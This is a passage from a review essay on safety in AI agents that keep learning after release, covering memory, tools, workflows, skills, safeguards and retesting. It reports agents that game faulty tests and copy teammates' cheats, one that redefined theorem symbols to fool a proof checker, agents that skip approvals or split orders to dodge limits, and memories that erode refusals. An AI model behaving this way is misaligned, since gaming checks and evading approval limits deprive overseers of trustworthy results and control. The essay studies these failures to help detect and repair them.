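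The researchers present SafeGene as a tool for models that developers update repeatedly, but they tested it on four separately fine-tuned versions of each model rather than on one model that learned four tasks in a row. The adapter may fit less well as the weights move further from those of the weakened copy, and adjusting its strength could not correct its direction if that became wrong.

### Optimizing each request for safety

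Test-time optimization can also serve safety. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, leave the weights unchanged and adjust the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model. Let $\Phi(X)$ be the harm score that a separate moderation system gives to the model's answer when the embeddings are $X$. The method adds small random changes $U_i$ to the embeddings, has the model answer each altered version, and estimates which direction lowers the score:

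$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i,$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the changes. It then moves $X$ a short way in the direction $-\hat{g}$ and repeats.

Adjusting the word embeddings nearly eliminated the answers that the moderation system flagged on 2,400 harmful requests, usually within two steps, in five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. The adjustments were so small that the embeddings still corresponded to the original words. On 210 harmless prompts with suspicious wording, harm scores did not rise and the answers kept their substance.

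These are strong results, but the same moderation system guided the changes and measured their success. Harmful answers that the system could not detect would have counted as safe, so the method shares the main weakness of output filters. It also takes a lot of compute, since the model has to write several answers for each step.

Saglam and Kalogerias's method has an advantage for a learning agent because it starts afresh with every request and uses the model's current weights, so there is no stored direction or adapter to go out of date. They did not test it on models whose weights had changed in use, though, and a model that had lost most of its refusals might need larger changes to its prompts.

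### Repeated training between updates

A short daily top-up of safety training could consist of character training, which teaches an agent the values and manner it should have. Experience at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, partly answers Chan's objection about the cost of repeating reinforcement learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model on users' reactions, checks the new version for regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. Under Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition, each version is a new release rather than deployment-time learning, but the cycle is close to what daily character training would require.

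Cursor's cycle does not include character training, and its published results concern usefulness. In one comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The model also picked up bad habits between updates. The training system discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a faulty command to read a file, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor corrected both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

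Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, since people who need working code will notice when they don't get it. This is convincing for code but less so for the office agent's approvals. An employee whose order arrives sooner because the agent skipped a step has no reason to complain, so the feedback would reward the agent for skipping it. Character training between updates would then have to counteract behavior that daily use kept reinforcing.

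### Single updates and long sequences

Most of these repairs have faced only one update.

| Repair | Longest test | Safety result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating safety examples | One further round of training | Compliance with harmful requests stayed at about 2% |
| Penalty for moving from a reference | Single rounds of different lengths | Virtually no persona drift |
| Leaving out large-gradient examples | Four tasks in sequence | Region of safe weights about as wide as before |
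| Gradient projection | Two stages of safety training | Better balance of safety and ability |
| SafeGene | One update to each of four versions per model | 11.5 points fewer harmful answers |
| Optimizing each request | One request at a time, no weight updates | Almost no flagged answers |
| Character training between updates | A proposal; Cursor's cycle has the schedule but not the character training | None |

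Four tasks are too few to reveal a slow decline. Suppose, hypothetically, that each cycle of learning and repair preserves 99% of a model's remaining tendency to refuse. After four cycles, the model would retain 96% of its original tendency, a loss that a test could easily miss. At one cycle every five hours, it would go through 144 cycles in a month and retain only about 24%.

Real losses may not compound like this. They would not build up if a repair returned the model to a fixed standard each time. The chemistry experiment suggests that repeating safety examples might do this, since every model ended near 2% however much damage the chemistry alone would have done. But some self-training agents have already become less safe in simulated deployments. Running the chemistry experiment a hundred times in a row on one model, with new subjects but the same safety samples, would directly test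 whether this repair lasts.

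## Simulated deployments of agents that build up memories, tools and skills

A deployed office agent would change many times, through its notes and tools as well as its weights. Researchers imitate this with simulated deployments, in which they give an agent a series of tasks, let it keep some of what it learns, and run the same safety tests before, during and after. The tasks are usually harmless, so if the agent becomes less safe, its own learning is the likely cause.

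Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran a broad set of these experiments. They describe an agent by four parts that experience can change: its model $M$, its memory $m$, its tools $T$ and its workflow $W$, meaning the sequence of steps it follows to do a job. A tool here is a piece of code that the agent writes or downloads and can reuse, so it is close to a skill. After task $i$, an update rule $f$ takes the agent's parts $\theta_i = (M, m, T, W)$, the record $\tau_i$ of what it did, and the feedback $r_i$, and produces the agent that meets the next task:

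$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i).$$

Designers choose $f$ to maximize the total score on the tasks, so nothing protects safety by default, just as in the outer loop of meta-learning. Shao and colleagues call unintended harmful changes "misevolution", and they tested all four parts.

### Self-training

To test changes to the model, Shao and colleagues used Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents and solves coding problems, and a program checks its answers. The table gives results before and after this self-training.

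| Starting model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of requests for malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

They also trained two of the smaller models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually. The starting models had little safety training to lose, so few people would deploy them as assistants, but safety declined in all four.

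The invented coding problems contained nothing harmful. When the researchers trained the 7B coding model to imitate its own correct solutions, instead of rewarding it for solving problems, its rate of safe responses fell further, to 52%. This drop agrees with the earlier evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

A second method, SEAgent, trains an agent to use a computer by giving it harder tasks as it improves. After training, the agent did something unsafe in 55.3% of risky test tasks, up from 39.5%. For example, it had refused to insert a horrifying picture into a video to frighten viewers, but did so after training. Greater skill explains some of the increase. In one test on an unsafe website, the untrained agent avoided the danger only because it got stuck after clicking on a text box, while the trained agent clicked through because it was able to finish the task.

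### Memory from harmless tasks

Memory can have a larger effect, even with the weights frozen. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B practice on 50 software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had worked. They then put those notes in its prompt and asked it for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its rate of harmful compliance rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases it did neither, presumably because it wrote incomplete or useless code. The same notes raised its success on the software problems from 46% to 60%, so a developer would have good reason to keep them.

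Memories of harmless tasks can make an agent more likely to comply with harmful requests, according to *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). On a test of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o complied with 37% of requests without memory and 51% with these memories. It complied with 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, so the increase came from the content of the memories rather than the longer prompt. All seven models in the study became less safe with memory. Retrieving more memories at a time made GPT-4o worse, as the Bayesian account of in-context learning would suggest if each memory counts as evidence that the agent should go ahead.

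Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the memories led the agent to act when it should have held back. In up to 39% of cases, depending on the model and test, the memories had only corrected formatting errors that had stopped the agent from completing any task, harmful or not. When the agents also stored memories of refusing harmful requests, they became safer but refused more harmless ones.

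### How one refund changed a service agent

Shao and colleagues followed one kind of memory failure as it developed. They simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds, with Qwen2.5-72B as the model. Each round went like this:

1. A model playing a customer writes a request.
2. The agent receives the request, the past success rate of each possible action, and examples of successes and failures.
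3. The agent chooses an action, such as a refund, an exchange or an explanation of the rules.
4. Another model, also playing the customer, rates the result.
5. The rating goes into the agent's memory.

Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had refunded a customer who made an unreasonable request and had received a high rating.

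A simple calculation shows how one event could do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent always picks the action with the best record:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{number of high ratings}}{\text{number of times tried}}.$$

After 50 rounds, explaining the rules has earned 40 high ratings in 50 tries, or 80%. The agent then gives its first refund and gets a high rating. Refunds now have a success rate of 1 in 1, or 100%, so the agent gives the next customer a refund too and gets another high rating. The rate for explanations stays at 80% because the agent has stopped explaining, and it would go back only if more than one in five refunds failed to earn a high rating. The loop does not record whether customers were entitled to the money.

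The office agent could get into the same loop after one skipped approval. The lesson it learned would stay in memory after the conversation ended, unlike a lesson from in-context reward hacking.

Shao and colleagues compared models on 40 cases they wrote in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a memory in which a bad action had scored well, followed by a new request. In one run, GPT-5 repeated the bad pattern in 14 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. When a user asked only what the exchange policy was, Gemini issued a full refund, citing a 99.5% success rate. It told a user who had been shot in the chest to rest and breathe deeply, because past users had disliked being sent to the emergency room. Claude sent the same kind of patient to the hospital and explained that safety mattered more than satisfaction scores.

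### Tools and workflows

An agent can write a flawed tool for a harmless task and later reuse it in a task where the flaw is dangerous. In a test with 25 pairs of tasks, the agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where security mattered. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average. One agent wrote a tool that checked whether a link belonged to a trusted site by comparing the end of the site's name. The tool later accepted a hostile site whose name ended in the same letters.

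Sometimes an agent used a working tool for a new task it didn't suit. One agent had written a tool that made two folders identical. When a user asked it to update a single settings file on a live system, it chose this tool, which would have deleted every other settings file in the folder. Checking a tool when the agent writes it would not prevent this, because the check covers only the tasks someone has in mind at the time.

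Agents also accepted dangerous tools from elsewhere. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 test cases, and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The model that refused most often did so only 7.3% of the time. This probably understates what the models could detect, since the researchers had told them to rely mainly on each project's description and use the code only for reference. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse unsafe projects, that model's refusal rate rose to 69%.

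Changes to the workflow had an equally large effect. A program called AFlow searched for 20 rounds for a better way to organize Qwen2.5-72B's work on coding problems, and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. But on requests for malicious code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and harmful compliance rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow looked harmless, as it had the model write three answers and then choose one.

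Choosing among answers can remove refusals by simple arithmetic. Suppose that each answer is a refusal with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and that the choosing step always prefers code to a refusal. The system then refuses only if all three answers are refusals, which has a probability of

$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%.$$

This is close to the measured 5.6%. Three answers to the same request are not really independent, so the match may be partly luck. In an example that Shao and colleagues examined, all three answers were malicious, and the model chose the one that would have been the most effective attack.

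### Partial repairs and newer models

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each route except the agents' own tools, for which they only proposed automatic checks.

| Route | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Extra safety training on 1,000 examples | Safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.8%; 64.0% originally |
| Memory, coding agent | A note that memories are "references", not rules | Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%; 99.4% originally |
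| Memory, 40 cases | A similar note | Unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average |
| Workflow | An instruction to avoid choosing unsafe answers | Refusals rose from 5.6% to 13.1%; 36.3% originally |

The note about memories did not reduce the coding agent's success on software problems, so using it has little downside. But none of these repairs restored the agent's original level of safety.

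In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. For three companies, the results of the memory test allow a rough comparison with the earlier ones:

| Company | Earlier model | Unsafe | Newer model | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 35% | GPT-5.2 | 62.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% |
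| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% |

Newer models were therefore not reliably safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, which shows that a model can resist this kind of memory. But Zhao and colleagues found that a different kind, memories of harmless web tasks, raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 17% to 22%.

The note about memories had erratic effects. For GPT-5.2, it lowered the unsafe rate in sales from 100% to zero but left the rate in customer service at 100%. Two other models became less safe in sales. A warning about outside code also worked for some models and not others. It cut the share of malicious projects that Gemini 3 Pro accepted from 95% to 3%, but three other models still accepted more than 80%.

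Learning from experience sometimes made agents safer. Liu, Yu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own standing instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tested them with 30 hidden attacks. The attacks' success rate fell for all four models, most sharply for Qwen3-32B, from 53% to 33%. Many popular posts on the site were about security, and an agent that spent the same time among careless agents might well have become less safe.

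None of these experiments tested whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on this question. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out that one success proves an attack works, but a repair has to hold wherever the bad lesson may have spread. For example, if a supervisor deletes the office agent's note that approval is optional, a purchasing template the agent wrote from that note may still leave out the approval step.

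### Simulated users, staged memories and model judges

Simulated users can reward bad behavior more consistently than real ones would. In one of their published prompts, Shao and colleagues instruct a model playing a customer to give a high score only if the sales agent lies about the product. These simulations also leave out people such as an accountant, who would notice if refunds tripled. But real users may give worse feedback in ways that no researcher has thought to simulate.

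The memories in the 40 cases were also staged. In the customer service cases, the memories showed refunds succeeding 99.5% of the time and explanations 2%, and the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. These cases measure what a model does with a badly biased memory, not how often an agent would build up such a memory by itself. The 100-round simulation comes closer to measuring that, but it used only one model.

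Most of the scores came from other models. Human experts disagreed with the judging model on at most two of the 40 cases for each tested model, which is reassuring, but the wording of the question is a bigger concern. Shao and colleagues report no unsafe responses from agents without memory, but they asked the judge whether memory had led the agent to an inappropriate decision, and a judge would have had trouble answering "yes" about an agent that had none. In the February tests, ten of the 11 models gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of sales cases even without memory, so memory explains only part of the problem, at least in sales.

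### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments on shared records avoid some of these weaknesses because a program can check whether an agent broke a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the hypotheses and analyses before the experiments began. Each agent was one session of a commercial model, most often GPT-5.6 Luna.

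The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Their instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent either submitted correct code and failed, or reported the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, where each submission was automatically labeled accepted or rejected.

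When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Agents cheated much less often when the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been overturned or rejected. In one experiment, 96% copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when the record added that an audit had reversed the decision. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then read them still cheated.

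Vaid's two suggested explanations are that an accepted cheat looks like permission and that it shows the agent code that works. Permission clearly matters, since one sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests raised cheating from 6% to 44% among agents that had not seen any cheat. But a rejected cheat gives no permission, so its effect probably comes mostly from showing the method. A firm that keeps its office agents' rejected shortcuts on file as warnings might therefore teach other agents how to take them.

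The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation. With an empty record, agents cheated on the next problem 70% of the time if they had seen a cheat accepted, and 32% of the time if they had not. The gap narrowed when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, to 39% against 32%. This is a good sign for agents that save notes instead of whole conversations, though the result must depend on what they write down.

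Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could read the unlabeled code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Of agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Over four rounds, the share of agents cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Warnings also had to come early. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82% did so if the system had already accepted the cheat.

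Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that such rankings may depend on the setting, since in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but in an experiment at Google DeepMind, an agent found one by itself. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agent discovered it could change the meaning of a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true and the checking program accepted it. It saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them, and the group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

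### Safeguards that learn too

If agents keep changing, their safeguards could change with them. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system that writes its own safety checks. When an agent plans an action, one model looks for risks and, if necessary, writes a small program to check for them. A second model searches a library for a similar check and merges the two. The system runs the result in an isolated environment, and another model inspects it for security flaws before it enters the library.

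EVOLVE had F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.92 on three sets of recorded agent behavior. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a safeguard catches more unsafe actions and raises fewer false alarms. The four other safeguards scored lower in every test, and some varied greatly between kinds of task. ShieldAgent, a model trained to judge agents' behavior, scored 0.83 on one set and 0.18 on another. One would expect this kind of failure from a tool built for fixed tasks.

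The growing library of checks contributed less than the open-ended search for risks. F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.89 without reuse of earlier checks, but it fell to 0.64 when the researchers replaced the open-ended search with a fixed list of categories. The main advantage thus came from assessing each action afresh, which a safeguard could do without any memory.

For two of the models, more than 20% of newly written safety checks contained security flaws on average. Inspection and repair reduced the share from 45% to 8% in one set of programming tasks. The inspection and the measurement both used the same ten categories of flaw, so other kinds could have gone unnoticed.

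A system like this could help catch the purchase that an office agent splits into two $3,500 orders. Once someone had recognized the trick, EVOLVE could write a check that adds up related orders, and every agent in the firm could use it. But Yang and colleagues tested their safeguards on agents that were not learning. An agent that kept learning might find a new way around the limit, such as spreading the orders over several weeks, which the safeguard would also have to detect.

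## Studies of whether tests stay valid after a system acquires skills

If an office agent passes a safety test in January, its developer would like to rely on the result in June. The test is valid for that purpose if the score of the released version supports a conclusion about the system people are using by then. In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, let $S(z)$ be the true score of a system in state $z$, and let $\hat{S}$ be the score that testers measured at release. Using the old score for the later system gives an error of

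$$S(z_{s,t}) - \hat{S} = \left[S(z_{0,0}) - \hat{S}\right] + \left[S(z_{s,t}) - S(z_{0,0})\right].$$

The first bracket is ordinary measurement error, which shrinks as testers add questions. The second is the change since release. It is zero for a frozen system, but for a system that learns it could be large, and no number of extra questions before release would reduce it. (Models that recognize tests are a separate threat, since they may behave differently in use from the first day.)

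### A coding assistant six months after its test

Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2026, imagines CodeBot, a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, has limited ability to exploit known security flaws, and writes secure code by default.

Six months of ordinary use could make these findings out of date, even if nobody attacks CodeBot. Security researchers have legitimate reasons to discuss vulnerabilities with it, and these discussions make it better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, saying they are security professionals. Most of them are telling the truth, so a system that learns from user satisfaction learns to comply.

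Barez says that such a test has a half-life, which suggests that its validity declines gradually. He proposes, among other remedies, requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state and retesting it automatically if it moves too far. That could work for CodeBot. But Barez considers only changes in weights, and excludes memory and retrieved documents because a developer can delete a harmful document. A skill is also a file that someone can delete, but it can change a system's abilities as soon as the agent opens it. A limit on how far the weights move would not detect this, because the weights have not changed.

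### How much skills raise scores

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents benefit from skills written by people. They ran 87 tasks with and without the relevant skills, three times each, and a program checked the results. They tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files and tools.

| Tasks | Success without skills | Success with skills |
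|---|---|---|
| Natural science (14) | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Office work (14) | 40.5% | 53.0% |
| Software engineering (16) | 37.6% | 49.2% |
| All tasks (87) | 33.9% | 50.5% |

All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In one task, agents had to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they mostly improvised and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the statistical distribution US government hydrologists use and the functions that fit it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. The agents could evidently do most of the work already and lacked a small amount of specialist knowledge.

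A typical skill would probably produce a smaller gain than the average reported. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the best quarter of those they had rated. They also made the right skills available to the agent. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested 84 of the tasks and found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load from a set that included irrelevant ones.

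The favorable conditions are still informative for a safety test, because someone who wanted to misuse a model would look for a good skill and tell the model to load it.

### Crossing a danger threshold with the same weights

Suppose a developer tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and requires stronger safeguards at a score of 50%. The model scores 35%, so the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. A month later, a user gives it a skill that adds 16 points. The model now scores 51%, above the threshold, although its weights have not changed.

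A larger test would not have prevented this. With 100 independent questions, a score of 35% has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 44%, safely below the threshold. Adding 16 points moves the interval to about 42% to 60%. The original result was accurate, but only for the model without the skill.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common in SkillsBench. Skills raised the number of combinations scoring above 50% from one to 11, out of 18. (A score of 50% on SkillsBench does not indicate danger.) With skills, MiniMax M2.7 also scored higher (34.9%) than the stronger GLM 5.1 did without them (32.7%). A developer who tested only the stronger model for danger, assuming that weaker ones are safer, could therefore be wrong.

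The developer could leave a safety margin. Allowing for the largest average gain in SkillsBench, 25.7 points, would mean adding safeguards at 24.3% instead of 50%. This might not be enough for a narrow test, because single tasks can change far more than averages. In one intrusion-detection task, success rose from zero to 81.5%. It would be better to test the model with the strongest relevant skills the testers can find or write, and to repeat the test when better ones appear. The margin would then only have to cover skills the testers had missed.

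### What paired tests can and cannot show

SkillsBench is a paired test, meaning that the same agent attempts the same tasks with and without a skill. If $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$ are its chances of success on task $x$ in the two conditions, the test estimates the average difference,

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x)\right].$$

Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, reviews such tests and explains that $\tau$ measures only whether making the skill available helps on average. Testers often want to know more, but two natural ways to find out can mislead them.

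Looking only at the runs in which the agent opened a skill can make a useless skill appear helpful. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time with or without the skill, but happens to open it only in runs that succeed. Those runs have a success rate of 100%, compared with 50% for independent runs without the skill, so the skill appears to add 50 points.

The other is to count the tasks that got worse. If an agent succeeds half the time in both conditions, then with one run of each, a quarter of tasks will show a success without the skill and a failure with it by chance alone. With three runs of each, the agent will still have fewer successes with the skill on about 34% of tasks. A tester who counted lost refusals this way could conclude that a harmless skill had damaged the model's safety. To make claims about individual tasks, testers need many runs of each one and a margin of error for the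 difference.

The best-known null result comes from *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 49 public software engineering skills on about 565 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The pass rate did not change for 39 skills, rose for seven and fell for three. The average rose only from 89.8% to 91.0%. The largest gain came from a skill with formulas for financial risk, from seven of ten tasks passed to all ten. Han and colleagues attribute the three losses to advice that suited a different version of the software.

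Most skills had only 10 to 14 tasks. All three losses and five of the seven gains were each a difference of only one task, so some could disappear in a second run. The main finding, that most of these skills had little effect, is much more reliable.

This result does not contradict SkillsBench. An agent that already passes 90% of its tasks has little room to improve, and Han and colleagues did not select for tasks that a skill makes easier. A danger test usually leaves more room to improve, as SkillsBench does, because a model that developers consider safe to release should fail most of it.

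A gain of zero can also mean two opposite things. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Gain* that for 24 of the 39 skills with zero gain, the agent passed every task with or without the skill. For the other 15, its pass rate was imperfect and did not change when the skill was added. In a danger test, the first pattern would mean that the model already has the dangerous ability, and the second would mean that this skill does not supply what the model lacks. Testers should therefore report the score without the skill as well as the gain.

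A model may score high without the skill only because the test is easy. Wang and colleagues wrote tasks to match a large set of public skills and checked whether each skill helped at least one other model. Nearly half of the high unaided scores came from tasks where the skill helped no other model, so those scores were weak evidence that the model had learned what the skill teaches.

Running a skill is a better test of it than reading its file. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) checked the text of 145 skills with fixed rules and with a language model as judge. Most skills passed both checks, but the two sets of scores hardly correlated (0.14). In live tests with 947 pairs of runs, having the skill improved the overall score in 72.8% of cases, which neither check could have established. However, the score favors runs with a skill because it partly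 measures whether the agent used the skill properly. They also found that the gain from a skill can shrink when a better model replaces the old one, so developers should measure skills again after updating a model.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

A user who supplies a skill makes a visible choice. It would be harder to control an agent that could cross a danger threshold by writing its own skills. So far, agents have been poor at writing skills that help them. In SkillsBench, three leading combinations of model and harness wrote skills for a task and then attempted it in a fresh session with only those skills. The self-written skills lowered their scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while skills written by people raised them by 18 to 25 points, both relative to having no skills.

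Li and colleagues read some of the records to find out why. Many agents never opened the skills they had been given, and in some runs the writing took effort away from the task. Other skills contained mistakes presented with confidence. One replaced a series of checks with a single script whose limits were too loose to catch its own implausible result. In the clearest success, the skill listed the exact items the checking program would inspect, so it was closer to an answer key than a reusable procedure.

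These agents wrote their skills before they had attempted the task or received any feedback. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a better chance to learn. It grouped 180 tasks into 30 families, and the tasks in each family shared an underlying procedure. An agent attempted three tasks from each family, and a separate model call wrote or revised skills using the record of each attempt and the feedback. The researchers then froze the skills and tested the agent on three harder tasks from the same family. One put the procedure in a new setting, one offered a shortcut that would pass a superficial check, and one required several skills at once.

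The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show why the final test was necessary. When retested on the tasks it had learned from, the model succeeded 48.9% of the time with its skills and 38.9% without them. On the new tasks, it succeeded 32.2% of the time with its skills and 37.8% without them. A tester who checked only the familiar tasks would have concluded that the agent had learned a general procedure. The drop on new tasks is five tasks out of 90 and may be chance, but the gain clearly did not carry over.

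The tasks with shortcuts come closest to testing conduct. When models used skills that agents had written and revised after failures, success on these tasks fell for six of the ten models and rose for one, with an average drop of about 5 points. This is weak evidence because each model attempted only 30 of these tasks, but it suggests that learned skills can make an agent more likely to take shortcuts without making it more capable.

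Agents that could look up condensed records of their earlier attempts averaged 37.6% success on new tasks, compared with about 34.7% without any memory. Turning experience into a skill therefore seems to discard useful details. This complicates oversight, since a short skill is easier for a supervisor to check than many records.

Skills written with human help did not do well here either. When Lei and colleagues supplied fixed skills, average success on the new tasks fell by 2.44 points, whereas SkillsBench found large gains. The difference is probably due to how well the skills fit the tasks, since Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in theirs to test whether agents could fill them. Developers have since replaced many of the models in both studies with stronger ones, so the weakness of self-written skills may not last.

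### Why single-skill tests do not add up

An office agent might have dozens of skills, and testing each separately would not show how it behaves with all of them. Zhang describes an experiment by Song and Wei, who started with 38 task-model pairs in which every supplied skill had raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. When they expanded these sets to 202 skills, the pass rate fell by 21 points. They attribute about 14 points of the drop to changes in which skills the agents opened. The rest may come from the extra material in the context, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

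SkillsBench shows a milder version of this pattern. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10. Adding a skill may also change how an agent behaves in runs where it never uses that skill, because the agent still reads the skill's description when deciding what to open.

Combinations of skills can be dangerous even when each skill is safe. Suppose one of the office agent's skills splits large orders into smaller ones for separate delivery, to save storage space, and another automatically submits any order under $5,000. Together they let a $7,000 purchase through without the finance director's approval. Twenty skills have more than a million combinations, so testers cannot try them all. They could instead test an agent's full skill library and the combinations in which one skill's output feeds into another, and repeat these tests whenever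 someone adds a skill.

### Testing a library or testing how it grows

A test of the full library still covers it at only one point in time. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, treats the library as part of the agent's state and each change to it as a learning step. The survey finds that benchmarks often report an agent's final performance but not how its library changed.

Testing a snapshot of an agent can show whether that agent is safe with its present skills. A developer who sells the agent to thousands of firms also needs to know how often its way of learning produces an unsafe skill library. The rate depends on the order of the tasks, the feedback, and the rules for accepting new skills, so measuring it requires many separate learning histories. Suppose that one firm in 100 ends up with an agent that skips approvals. A simulation of 20 firms would have an 82%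 chance of containing no such agent. The developer would need to simulate 299 firms to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Benchmarks also change over time, which complicates retesting. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used an 87-task version of SkillsBench. Only 79 of those tasks were in the 86-task version that an earlier study used, and some of the shared tasks had new instructions or skills. Testers can attribute a later rise in score to learning only if they use exactly the same tasks in both tests and keep the agent from learning from them.

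### Testing the whole trajectory

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose tests that focus on how a system changes. They describe a system at any moment by its behavioral profile, which combines its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Testers would map the profiles that a system could reach and forecast how a particular system's profile will change.

For the first goal, they recommend a sandbox, a controlled environment in which the system can learn as it would in use:

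1. Testers put copies of the system through long series of tasks over many sessions. They can write the tasks in advance, have simulated users react to what the system does, or let the system choose what to do next.
2. After each task, the system receives feedback and learns through all the mechanisms it will have after release, such as memory, skills and weight updates.
3. At regular intervals, testers pause the learning, run a fixed set of ability and safety tests, and then let the learning continue.

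Pausing learning during tests addresses Chan's concern that a system might adapt to frequent tests. SkillEvolBench similarly freezes the skills, but only once, and it measures task success rather than safety. A closer example is the simulated service agent that Shao and colleagues tested every ten rounds. A single test at round 50 would have missed the collapse that followed.

The repeated tests also have to be broad, since learning can change behavior that seems unrelated. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to bring up goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. The change was harmless, but a test of only the rewarded trait would not have detected it.

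The sandbox also supplies data for the second goal. Each history records a system's state, its next experiences, and its profile afterward. A predictive monitor could be trained on these histories to warn when a customer's agent is likely to cross a danger threshold. Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which predicts how many examples will bring out a persona, is an early version for learning within one context. Pacchiardi and colleagues want such monitors to give uncertainty estimates and flag histories that look like an attack.

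Predicting an agent's failures accurately does not guarantee that intervening will help. Zhang cites a study of a critic that predicted failures very well on recorded runs, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the critic could interrupt live runs, one model's success rate fell by 26 points because the critic disrupted runs that would have succeeded. A monitor that paused an office agent's learning would also need to be tested on live runs.

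### Sensitivity to small differences and multiple attractors

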